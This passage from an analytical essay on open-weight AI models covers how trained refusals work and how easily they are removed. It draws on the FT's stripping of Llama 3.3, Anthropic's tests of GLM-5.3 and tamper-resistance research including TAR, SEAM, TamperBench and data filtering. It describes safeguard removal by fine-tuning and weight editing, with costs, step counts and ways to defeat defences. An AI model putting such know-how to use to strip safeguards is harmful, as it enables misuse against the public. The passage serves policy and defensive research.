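The fifth premise is now the most outdated. In August 2025 Brooks wrote that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". Such an advantage is usually called uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone over what they could manage with other tools. At the time he could point to considerable uncertainty among experts.

By 2026 his assessment had changed. He told a16z that the uplift from AI, including visual AI, was "meaningful" and in some areas "significant over the baseline". He did not specify the areas. He was speaking for an image company, so he may have been thinking mainly of fake sexual images.

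For hacking, however, the 2025 claim that attackers gain only a negligible advantage no longer holds, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. This doesn't show that any particular open release has caused a disaster, and defenders use the same models.

The change still matters to the argument. In the essay, Brooks argued that open models added little to catastrophic risk because they offered little help and because mitigations elsewhere in the supply chain still worked. As the first reason weakens, the argument depends more on the second, and therefore on the same outer layers that are only partly built.

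### Evidence before release

Brooks could still say that regulators should restrict open models only once the evidence is good enough. But the most convincing evidence of danger may be a disaster, and by then nobody can recall the weights. The public loses some months of benefit if a regulator delays a harmless model, whereas the regulator cannot reverse a decision to permit a dangerous one.

The problem is more serious in biology. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried that capable models might let people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while a defence would take years even in the best case. To settle such questions, he proposed that the law require rigorous testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

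Brooks has two answers. The first is that precaution also does lasting harm, because an economy that comes to depend on a few suppliers will not easily escape them. That is true, but governments can deal with monopolies, though slowly, and they have no comparable way to deal with a file that anyone can copy. His better answer is that he, like Amodei, favours testing before release, which puts the two closer on that point than the quarrel over open models would suggest.

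Brooks may disagree with Özcan and colleagues about what should happen when a model does badly. They propose that a model's openness should depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Brooks puts it on whoever wants to restrict the model. In the 2026 interview he welcomed laws that make developers disclose their evaluations, and praised California for moving in that direction. He objected to laws that define acceptable risk, arguing that closed developers can meet such a standard much more easily than open ones.

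Under his scheme, a developer whose evaluators found a dangerous capability would have to report it and explain its decision, but could still publish the weights unless a regulator intervened. To intervene, the regulator would have to gather strong evidence of an unacceptable risk before the release date. Brooks asked in 2025 whether developers, regulators or courts should decide what risk is acceptable. His proposals leave the first decision with the developer, and he has not said what test result should take that decision away from the developer.

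## Refusal training and how easily it is undone

Brooks's first layer consists of the developer's own safeguards. Trained refusals are the ones users notice most, and they are also easy to remove because of how a model learns them.

### What the training changes

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. A training program has the model predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection, and adjusts the weights to make the correct piece a little more probable. Predicting a chemistry textbook well requires a good deal of knowledge of chemistry, and predicting computer code well requires a good deal of knowledge of programming. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, including text that nobody should help to write, and it does not consistently refuse.

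The developer then trains the model to act as an assistant. This stage includes refusal training, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with suitable replies, typically a refusal and perhaps an offer of safer help, and trains the model until such replies are much more probable than compliance. Many developers also have people or another model grade the answers, and reward the better ones. The examples have to include harmless requests that look harmful, or the model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process (stop a program).

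Refusal training acts on what the model writes. A model that could write a password stealer but declines earns the same reward as a model that has no idea how to write one, so nothing in the training pushes the model to lose the knowledge. Much of that knowledge also has innocent uses. A model can't warn someone against mixing two cleaning products unless it has learned what the mixture gives off. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove from a model even when people try.

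A fairly small change to the weights can therefore turn a model that refuses requests into one that complies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes a 2024 study by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, which found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part made models much more willing to answer.

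Someone who holds the weights can undo refusals by training the model further on examples of compliance or by editing the weights directly. The further training need not teach the model anything about the dangerous subject, because it learned that in pretraining. Most of the model's other abilities can survive either method. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) concluded in a July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

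### Refusals lost by accident

Casper and colleagues cite studies going back to 2023 in which both hostile and benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released. Benign fine-tuning affects more deployers, since most people who fine-tune a model are thinking about their own product and not about the model's refusals.

Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on its own contracts, using examples that all pair a request with a helpful answer and never include a refusal. Training adjusts whichever weights make those answers more probable, and the model's refusals may depend on some of the same weights. No example in the data trains the model to keep refusing. The model gets better at drafting leases, but it may also become more willing to help with requests it used to decline.

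The firm may well not notice the loss, because it will test the model on leases. If only its own lawyers use the model, the loss may never matter. But if the firm puts the model on its website to answer the public's questions, anyone can ask it for anything, and the firm will have to explain the answers. The firm may have chosen the model partly for its published safety results, which describe the model before the firm changed it.

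Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are also often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes across borders, which makes it difficult to establish who is accountable for a harm. A clinic might start from a version that another company had already adapted for medicine. If the clinic's chatbot then gives a patient dangerous advice, both the clinic and the company can truthfully say they never tried to weaken its refusals.

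Honest deployers can do a good deal about this. They can repeat the refusal tests after every change, include some refusals in their own training examples, and put a filter around the finished product. But they have to know that the problem exists, and they can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another. (Benchmarks such as TamperBench apply the same modifications to many models for this reason.)

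### Ten minutes with a Llama model

Deliberately removing guardrails used to take some expertise. In May 2026, the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using free software from a public code-sharing site and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The Irish Times carries the FT's account in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

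The FT and Alice, an AI safety group, also tested altered models together. A version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors, generated code to steal credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

The FT's demonstration produced a few striking answers, but the newspaper didn't report a compliance rate or assess whether the answers would have helped a criminal. Still, even a small sample is enough to show that a newspaper can remove safety features in ten minutes. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the FT that removing them was now much easier for the average person.

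The average person may not need to remove a model's safeguards, because others have posted versions with them already removed. The software's developer told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the previous year, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since one person may download many models and automated systems download them too. Stokel-Walker separately reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, a count that doesn't rely on the developer's claims.

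Neither count measures what people do with the models. The software's author told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals turns a model into "an answering machine", and some people, such as those who investigate cyberattacks, have legitimate reasons to want one. The 13 million downloads therefore can't all be counted as attempts at harm, though if even a small share were made with bad intentions, that would be a lot of people.

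### GLM-5.3

By the time of the FT's test, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 were well behind the best models. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched on 14 August 2026, is a more serious case. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

Z.ai says it held back the weights for two weeks after the launch to finish its safety evaluation and hardening, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Baptista and Chen's news story on the launch reported that the company also described several layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training remains in place when someone runs a private copy of the model.

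Anthropic tested both GLM-5.3's ability and its refusals. All the tests took place in isolated environments. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and restricted to trusted defenders because of its skill at hacking. Vonk gives the detailed figures.

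In one test, the models had to build a complete, working attack on known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a harder test, on 100 tasks involving open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, had both scored zero, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. That conclusion rests on a few successes, but other work in the study supports it. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's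 computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

To test refusals, Anthropic placed the model in simulated scenarios and tried three ways of getting it to carry out a harmful task, with 50 runs of each. When the testers gave the model an innocent-sounding explanation, it complied in 64 per cent of runs. When they used a kind of control over the model's text that Anthropic's own service doesn't offer, it complied in 92 per cent. After they edited the weights to remove its refusals, it complied in all 50 runs.

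The altered model may still refuse occasionally even though it complied with all fifty requests, since a model that complies 94 per cent of the time would produce that result about once in twenty tries. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, it refused between 2 and 12 per cent, whereas the original had refused more than 90 per cent. Its scores on science questions did not drop, but that is an indirect check and doesn't establish that it writes exploits as well as the original.

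The edit took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Even that is much more than the FT's ten minutes, and the model is far too large for a laptop, so a model's size provides some protection. But a criminal group can afford $1,200, and only one person has to pay it. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release.

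Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards". That is a fair judgement of how the refusals held up, but it omits the work on safeguards that Z.ai says it did. Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. CAISI's results on ability are less favourable to GLM-5.3 than Anthropic's. CAISI put the model about four months behind the best American ones and scored it 61.1 per cent on the browser test, against 100 per cent for the leader. The methods differed, so the two sets of results are compatible. CAISI took the best of three attempts, gave partial credit and compared GLM-5.3 with the best American score, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and compared it with a model from the spring. Because the weights are public, other laboratories can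 repeat the refusal tests without asking Anthropic or Z.ai.

### Known, shared and limited

Google told the FT that the direct editing of weights was "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and that its own open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Google is right that all open models have this weakness, so it can't be singled out for carelessness. But the weakness also means that evaluating a model before launch can't establish what people will be able to do with it a day later.

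Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company told the FT that it assesses what its open models can do before release and withholds any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. This is a better reply than Google's, because a developer who judges a model by its capabilities can allow for the loss of refusals. How well this policy works depends on whether the developer counts refusals among the mitigations.

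Others answer that closed models fail too. The FT acknowledged that skilled groups had bypassed the safeguards on the most advanced ones, and Transformer ran an article in October 2026 under the headline "Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election". Anthropic's finding that its attacks on GLM-5.3 did not work against safeguarded Claude models therefore applies only to those attacks. But a trick that gets past a closed model's safeguards (a jailbreak) works only until the company learns to block it, whereas an altered copy of an open-weight model keeps complying without any tricks.

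The most substantial reply is that an altered model is only as dangerous as its capabilities allow. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so a model that couldn't write a working exploit before still can't. This is a good reason not to worry much about Llama 3.3, whose answer about a poison is the sort of fact found in a toxicology reference. This argument weakens as open models improve. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Anyone who removed GLM-5.2's refusals would therefore have had, on those tasks, roughly the abilities of a leading closed model from four months earlier, without its safeguards.

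So far there is little public sign of the consequences. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is not long, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether one was used at all. Defenders may also have gained from the release, as Anthropic itself accepts. Z.ai made the same argument at launch, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools as well as a few selected companies.

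### People who leave the model alone

Most people who use an open-weight model never edit its weights, and for them refusals work as the developer intended. Someone in distress who asks a chatbot about ways to hurt themselves can get a refusal and a suggestion of where to find help, even if the small company that built the chatbot never considered the question. A teenager who asks for malware on a whim is likely to be refused and may well not try again. Even GLM-5.3 refused more than nine in ten clearly harmful requests before Anthropic altered it.

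Refusals also require a misuser to take a deliberate step, such as looking for an altered version of the model or inventing a cover story. Anyone who has done so will find it harder to claim later that the harm was an accident.

Refusal training varies considerably in quality between models, which matters to anyone who relies on the original version. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open models tested, but that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. The unmodified model would also help develop cyber exploits.

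## Training methods meant to survive tampering

Ordinary refusals are easy to remove, so researchers have looked for training methods that make a safeguard hard to remove even for someone who has the weights. They call this property tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing a model's weights or internal activity while keeping the model capable.

### A problem in two stages

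The defender moves first and chooses the weights, *θ*. After release, the attacker changes them into *A*(*θ*) within some budget, and the defender can't respond. The defender wants the altered model either to stay safe, because it still refuses harmful requests or still lacks the dangerous knowledge, or to be made useless by the changes.

A tamper-resistant model must also be good at ordinary tasks before anyone attacks it, because a developer could trivially achieve resistance alone by releasing a model with random weights. Resistance also has to be judged against a limited attacker budget, because an attacker with unlimited money could train a new model with no safeguards. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare the problem to rating a safe. One common rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with ordinary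 burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Two older kinds of defence, unlearning and circuit breakers, largely don't account for an attacker altering the model after release. Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject, often by pushing the internal activity that text on the subject produces towards random noise. With circuit breakers, the developer similarly trains the model so that a harmful request no longer produces the internal activity that used to lead to a harmful answer.

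Unlearning and circuit breakers can both work well against clever prompts, but they work poorly once someone retrains the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested an unlearning method called RMU on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. RMU cut the model's score on a multiple-choice biosecurity test from 70.5 per cent to 31.2 per cent, where guessing gives 25 per cent. After a range of fine-tuning attacks, the score averaged 64.9 per cent. In a separate test, harmful prompts succeeded after tampering 84.8 per cent of the time against a model with circuit breakers, compared with 72.5 per cent against one with ordinary refusal training.

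### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, makes simulated attacks part of the training. It looks for the weights *θ* that minimize

*λ* · E[*S*(*A*(*θ*))] + *μ* · *R*(*θ*)

Here *A* is a simulated attack drawn at random from a collection, and E is the average over that collection. *S* is the safety loss, which is low when the attacked model is still safe. *R* is the penalty for losing ordinary ability, which is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was before. *λ* and *μ* are the weights on these two terms. For biology, *S* had four times the weight of *R*.

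TAR starts from a model that has undergone unlearning. In each training round, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker might. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the copy processes a batch of examples. The program then measures the safety loss on the attacked copy. For dangerous knowledge, this loss is lowest when the copy gives every word the same probability of coming next in a dangerous text.

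Next, the program calculates how the copy's weights would have to change to reduce the loss. It applies this correction directly to the original model because the ideal method, tracing the effect of the original weights through all 64 steps of the attack, may not be feasible. It averages the corrections from several simulated attacks and adds another, calculated from ordinary text, to protect the model's general ability. Then it adjusts the original weights once, discards the copies and starts again. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 of these rounds.

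The choice of safety loss mattered. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead held the simulated attacker back throughout the attack.

TAR seemed to work well for restricting biosecurity knowledge. The biosecurity score was 28.1 per cent before tampering and averaged 35.2 per cent after 26 attacks, far below the 64.9 per cent for RMU. TAR helped less with refusals, as harmful prompts still succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time after tampering.

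### Models that break when retrained

TAR tries to keep a model safe after an attack, whereas a self-destructing model is meant to become useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes one built with a method called SEAM.

Their method relies on gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase a model's error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient on harmful examples and *g*ₒ the gradient on ordinary ones. If the two point in opposite directions, every step that makes the model better at harmful tasks makes it worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model towards that state by minimizing

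*U*(*θ*) + *α* · *P*(*θ*) + *β* · cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ₒ)

The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *U* falls as the model gets worse at producing harmful answers. Lowering *U* forces an attacker to train for longer, so more damage builds up. *P* is the model's error on examples of refusals, and keeping it low stops the training from ruining the model before release.

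In each round, SEAM draws three batches of examples: harmful requests with harmful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary requests with ordinary answers. It calculates how to reduce each term and then adjusts the weights. Reducing the cosine exactly would require knowing how the gradients change with every weight, which is too much to compute for a large model, so SEAM estimates this by changing the weights slightly and recalculating the gradients.

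SEAM lowered the average score of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks about as well as the original. Their strongest harmful fine-tuning reduced the general score to below 30 per cent, close to guessing on some of the tests. None of their attacks produced a model that was both harmful and reasonably capable.

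SEAM sets the gradients against each other at the released weights, but they may not stay opposed once an attacker has moved the weights some distance. An attacker can also train on ordinary examples at the same time to repair the damage. SEAM held up when Wang and colleagues tried some attacks of this sort, but they say that attacks designed to preserve ability need more study, and they did not test very large models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, whose test models include a self-destructive one, raises the separate problem that a user who manipulates prompts or the model's internal activity may not need to retrain it at all.

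### Why developers and outside testers disagree

The encouraging results for TAR and SEAM come from their developers. Casper and colleagues found that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most.

Some of that gap could come from the difference in units, since 10,000 examples in batches of 32 amount to only about 300 steps. But for TAR, both figures are in steps. An earlier version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues broke the defence with 1,000-step attacks that the paper itself had described. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

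Qi and colleagues studied TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, using models that the methods' developers had released. They mostly kept to attacks that the developers said the models could resist, and found several reasons why the original tests had been too favourable.

One problem with the original tests was that the results depended partly on luck. RepNoise's test code always presented the training examples in the same order, so each attack had only one possible outcome. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, some runs failed as reported, but others removed the protection almost completely. Results for TAR also varied between runs. An attacker needs only one run to succeed, and for each of three attacks on TAR, the best of five runs raised the biosecurity score above 60 per cent, near the undefended model's level.

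Attacks also succeeded more reliably with standard training software than with the developers' own, and a slightly different training schedule made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR depended on instability at the start of fine-tuning, when the first few steps changed the weights so much that the model broke, which steadier training avoided. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected their first safety loss because it protected only against the first steps of fine-tuning, and its replacement seems to have kept some of that weakness.

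The test of dangerous knowledge could also give misleading results. An early TAR model scored at chance level when testers looked only at which letter it favoured for each multiple-choice question. It scored above 45 per cent when they put the questions in its usual chat format and graded its full answers. A later version fixed this fault, but fine-tuning it on text chosen to exclude the dangerous subject still restored much of its score. The model could hardly have learned the subject from that text, so the "unlearned" knowledge must still have been there.

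Finally, TAR's main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute and that both teams found could get past the defence. A real attacker would use one of those two, but the average gives them very little weight.

Two case studies can't settle the matter for every method, but later work by one of RepNoise's developers supports the same conclusion. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared ten earlier defences by the number of steps needed to bring a model's biosecurity score above 60 per cent. When the attack made very small adjustments, several defences lasted for all 510 steps of the test. With the largest adjustments tried, nine of the ten failed after about 20 to 66 steps, and the tenth, a model trained on filtered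 data, lasted about 126. The defences should be judged by the lower figures, because the attacker chooses the size of the adjustments.

### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights each. Five were defended variants of one Llama 3 model, including versions with TAR and circuit breakers. For these, they used the weights that the defences' developers had published, so errors in rebuilding the defences can't explain the results.

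The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, one by changing all the weights and the other by training a small add-on. Three use harmful examples, one of them in several languages. Another three teach the model to comply with requests presented in a particular way. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing the weights. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 sets of options and kept the most harmful outcome.

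A grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Altered models counted only if they lost no more than 10 per cent of their original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search could have picked models too damaged to be of much use. One Qwen model, for instance, fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent on the general test when the search selected only for harmful answers.

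All 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Even benign fine-tuning raised scores, which is further evidence that deployers can weaken refusals by accident.

The defended variants did little better. CRL, which extends the circuit-breaker idea, reached 0.87, against 0.88 for the same Llama model without a defence. It helped somewhat with benign fine-tuning, where it averaged 0.26 and the undefended model averaged 0.35. TAR reduced the worst case by 0.12. Even that reduction may overstate TAR's protection, because TAR had badly damaged the model's general ability before any attack, and the grader gives lower scores to poor answers.

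Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and none withstood all the attacks. The seven did not include SEAM but did include SDD, another method meant to make a model's answers deteriorate under harmful training. For two of the three models, the version defended with SDD had an average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended version's.

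The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used data containing only 2 per cent harmful examples. After some tuning, a method called Booster cut the harm score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score on a Llama model with Booster was 0.41. A defence like this could be useful to a deployer whose training data contains a few harmful examples that nobody noticed.

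TamperBench has limits. It tests refusals, but TAR's developers had reported their best results for restricting knowledge, so the benchmark tests TAR where it is weaker. The grader judges whether an answer looks specific and convincing, not whether it would work. Most of the models are small, although preliminary tests on two larger ones gave no sign that larger models resist tampering better. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 under an attack that took the 8-billion version to 0.83.

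### The cost to ordinary users

A defence that weakens the model affects everyone who uses it, including the great majority who would never tamper with it. TAR's developers found that it lowered scores in unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and outside testers found larger drops. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the later TAR model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4 per cent to 4.8 per cent, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Hossain and colleagues measured a fall from about 45 per cent to 18 per cent on their general test, eight points of which came from failing to give answers in the requested format.

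The developers' figure probably looks milder because it comes from a multiple-choice test, and a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still choose the right letter fairly often. The defence can also weaken other safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that the TAR model complied with one set of harmful requests unrelated to weapons 32 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent before the defence.

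Some loss of general ability is hard to avoid when dangerous and ordinary knowledge overlap, as they do in biology. But developers won't use a method if the loss is too large. A developer that gives up ten points of general ability will lose customers to rivals that don't, and attackers can use the rivals' models too. Most developers would accept SEAM's loss of less than one point if outside tests confirmed both that figure and the protection.

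### What a step costs

Even if a defence did withstand thousands of steps, it might not stop many people. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Suppose one step takes a second on a rented machine costing $20 an hour. Three thousand steps then take 50 minutes and cost about $17. If a better defence makes the attacker take ten times as many steps, the attack takes a little over eight hours and costs $167, which would hardly deter a criminal group. Larger models cost more per step. Anthropic spent roughly $4,400 removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, a far larger model than any in these tests.

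The cost of one successful run also leaves out some of the attacker's expenses. An attacker may have to try many options before finding one that works. Forty attempts at $17 each, to match TamperBench's search, would cost about $670. The attacker also needs suitable training data and the skill to run the search. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be. Data on a dangerous specialist subject could cost more than the computing, but examples that only teach a model to stop refusing are easy to find.

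The money, time, skill and data an attacker needs are therefore a better measure of tamper resistance than the number of steps. Testers could report how harmful and how capable a model becomes at each level of attacker resources. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, does part of this by tracking a model throughout fine-tuning instead of testing it only before and after.

An attacker has no reason to spend even $17 on a defended model if an undefended one of similar ability is available free. And because altered copies spread, a defence has to be too expensive to break for even the most determined attacker who is willing to share a copy.

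### Slowing down learning, and the limits of doing so

Complete protection is impossible in principle, because an attacker who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch can always get one without safeguards. The practical question is how close a defence can bring the cost of removing safeguards to the cost of training that model. Rosati and colleagues have given the clearest answer so far for defences that make a model slow to retrain.

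How many steps training needs depends partly on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights change. High curvature forces the trainer to take small steps, because large ones overshoot. With the best general gradient-based method, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given result grows roughly with the square root of the curvature, so a hundredfold increase in curvature means about ten times as many steps.

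Rosati and colleagues' method, spectral deformation, increases the curvature without changing the model's answers. A toy model might multiply its input by 3 and then by 1. Replacing these numbers with 3 million and one millionth leaves the output the same. But adding 0.001 to the second number now changes the output by 3,000 times the input, instead of 0.003 times. Spectral deformation does something similar to a few layers of a real model, greatly enlarging each layer's strongest effects and adding another layer to cancel the enlargement. For a model with 20 billion weights, this takes less than 15 seconds.

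With a large enough multiplier, every standard fine-tuning attack in the tests made the model collapse, usually within a few dozen steps. Before any attack, the method changed the model's general test scores by no more than about a point. A serious drawback is that it blocks all fine-tuning, so a law firm, for example, could no longer adapt the model to its contracts. For many customers, that would remove one of the main reasons to choose open weights.

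Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. By making the model about *k* times larger, the attacker can reduce the defender's multiplier to its *k*th root, so a multiplier of a million shrinks to 100 if *k* is 3. The defender can choose a larger multiplier with almost no effort, but the computation the attacker needs grows far more slowly than the multiplier. In a test on a small model, overcoming a multiplier of 10 million increased the time per training step only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

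Under fairly standard assumptions about how models are built, the result applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing convergence, in which training settles on a solution. It does not show that every form of tamper resistance must fail. Rosati and colleagues conclude that these convergence-slowing defences can help when nobody is trying to defeat them, for instance by preventing accidental loss of safeguards, and can meaningfully hinder attackers with little computing power. They offer little protection against a state weapons programme.

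Rosati and colleagues suggest looking instead at encryption and hardware that can verify what it is running. These might offer stronger guarantees, but Casper and colleagues note that a model locked to approved hardware is no longer open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run it independently. They also raise the possibility that training a finished model can never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

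Researchers are still working on defences for finished models. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which, like TAR, trains against simulated attacks. It makes longer simulated attacks practical by calculating how an attack shifts the weights and reusing that shift for several rounds of defence. In its developers' tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, harmful prompts succeeded 18 per cent of the time after one attack, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary safety training and 91 per cent for TAR. When the attack used a different set of harmful training data, the success rate on the same benchmark was 71 per cent for PATCHER and 76 per cent for ordinary training. Because PATCHER's benefit depends so much on the attacker's choice of data, it needs outside testing before anyone relies on it.

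Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, applied the defence earlier, during a model's original training. They filtered medical text out of the training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. To bring a model with 1 billion weights up to an unfiltered model's level, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. This is again the developers' own result, on a small model, but they compared their method with data filtering, which lasted longest of the ten defences Rosati and colleagues tested.

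## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The defences in TamperBench instead start from a model that already has the knowledge and try to keep people from accessing it.

Changing the weights to remove refusals would stop a filtered model from refusing, but its answers would be of little use because it has learned little about the subject. Getting useful answers would require training the model on the subject, which takes suitable texts and usually more training than removing refusals does.

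### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training language models from scratch, with and without biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. Their stand-in for the most dangerous knowledge was fairly harmless and included facts about how viruses mutate and how researchers modify them.

A training collection holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many to read each one closely, so the first stage is a crude keyword search. A language model drew up the list of terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, and a simple program searched the collection for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data.

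A word like "pathogen" also appears in harmless text, such as advice on washing lettuce, so a second stage checks the documents that the search flagged. A classifier, in this case a small language model trained on about 198,000 examples of unwanted documents, ordinary biology and general text, estimates how likely each document is to belong to the unwanted subject. The pipeline drops the document if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. Because the classifier read only about one document in twelve, it needed 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the main model did.

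For the main part of training, O'Brien and colleagues used only the keyword search and dropped everything it flagged, which must have included a lot of harmless biology. For the final part, which used higher-quality text, they compared the keyword search alone, which removed 9.4 per cent of the documents, with the keyword search and classifier together, which removed 5 per cent.

### Ten thousand steps

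The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. On biosecurity questions, they scored about the same as random guessing when they had to assess each possible answer separately. Circuit breakers did slightly better than data filtering when the model was given all the options at once.

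The advantage of data filtering appeared after tampering. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the unwanted biology. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times the fine-tuning that defences added to finished models could withstand.

They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. In the models with circuit breakers, this quickly disabled the safeguard and those models' biosecurity scores rose, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights. The filtered models' scores did not change, which is the best evidence in the study that they lacked the knowledge.

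Adding false biology to the training data gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50, and that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. A more aggressive attack may need far fewer steps, as it did in Rosati and colleagues' comparison.

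O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap and expect the data to be the main obstacle. The biosecurity test and the related datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a good collection. They acknowledge that this is a guess, because nobody has established how good the data must be. An attacker with one project may need much less data than a collection covering the whole field.

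The test is also a limited measure of danger. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50 per cent on the standard version, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They removed the questions that other models could guess, but the rest still test factual recall, and making a weapon takes much more than recall.

### Text supplied in the prompt

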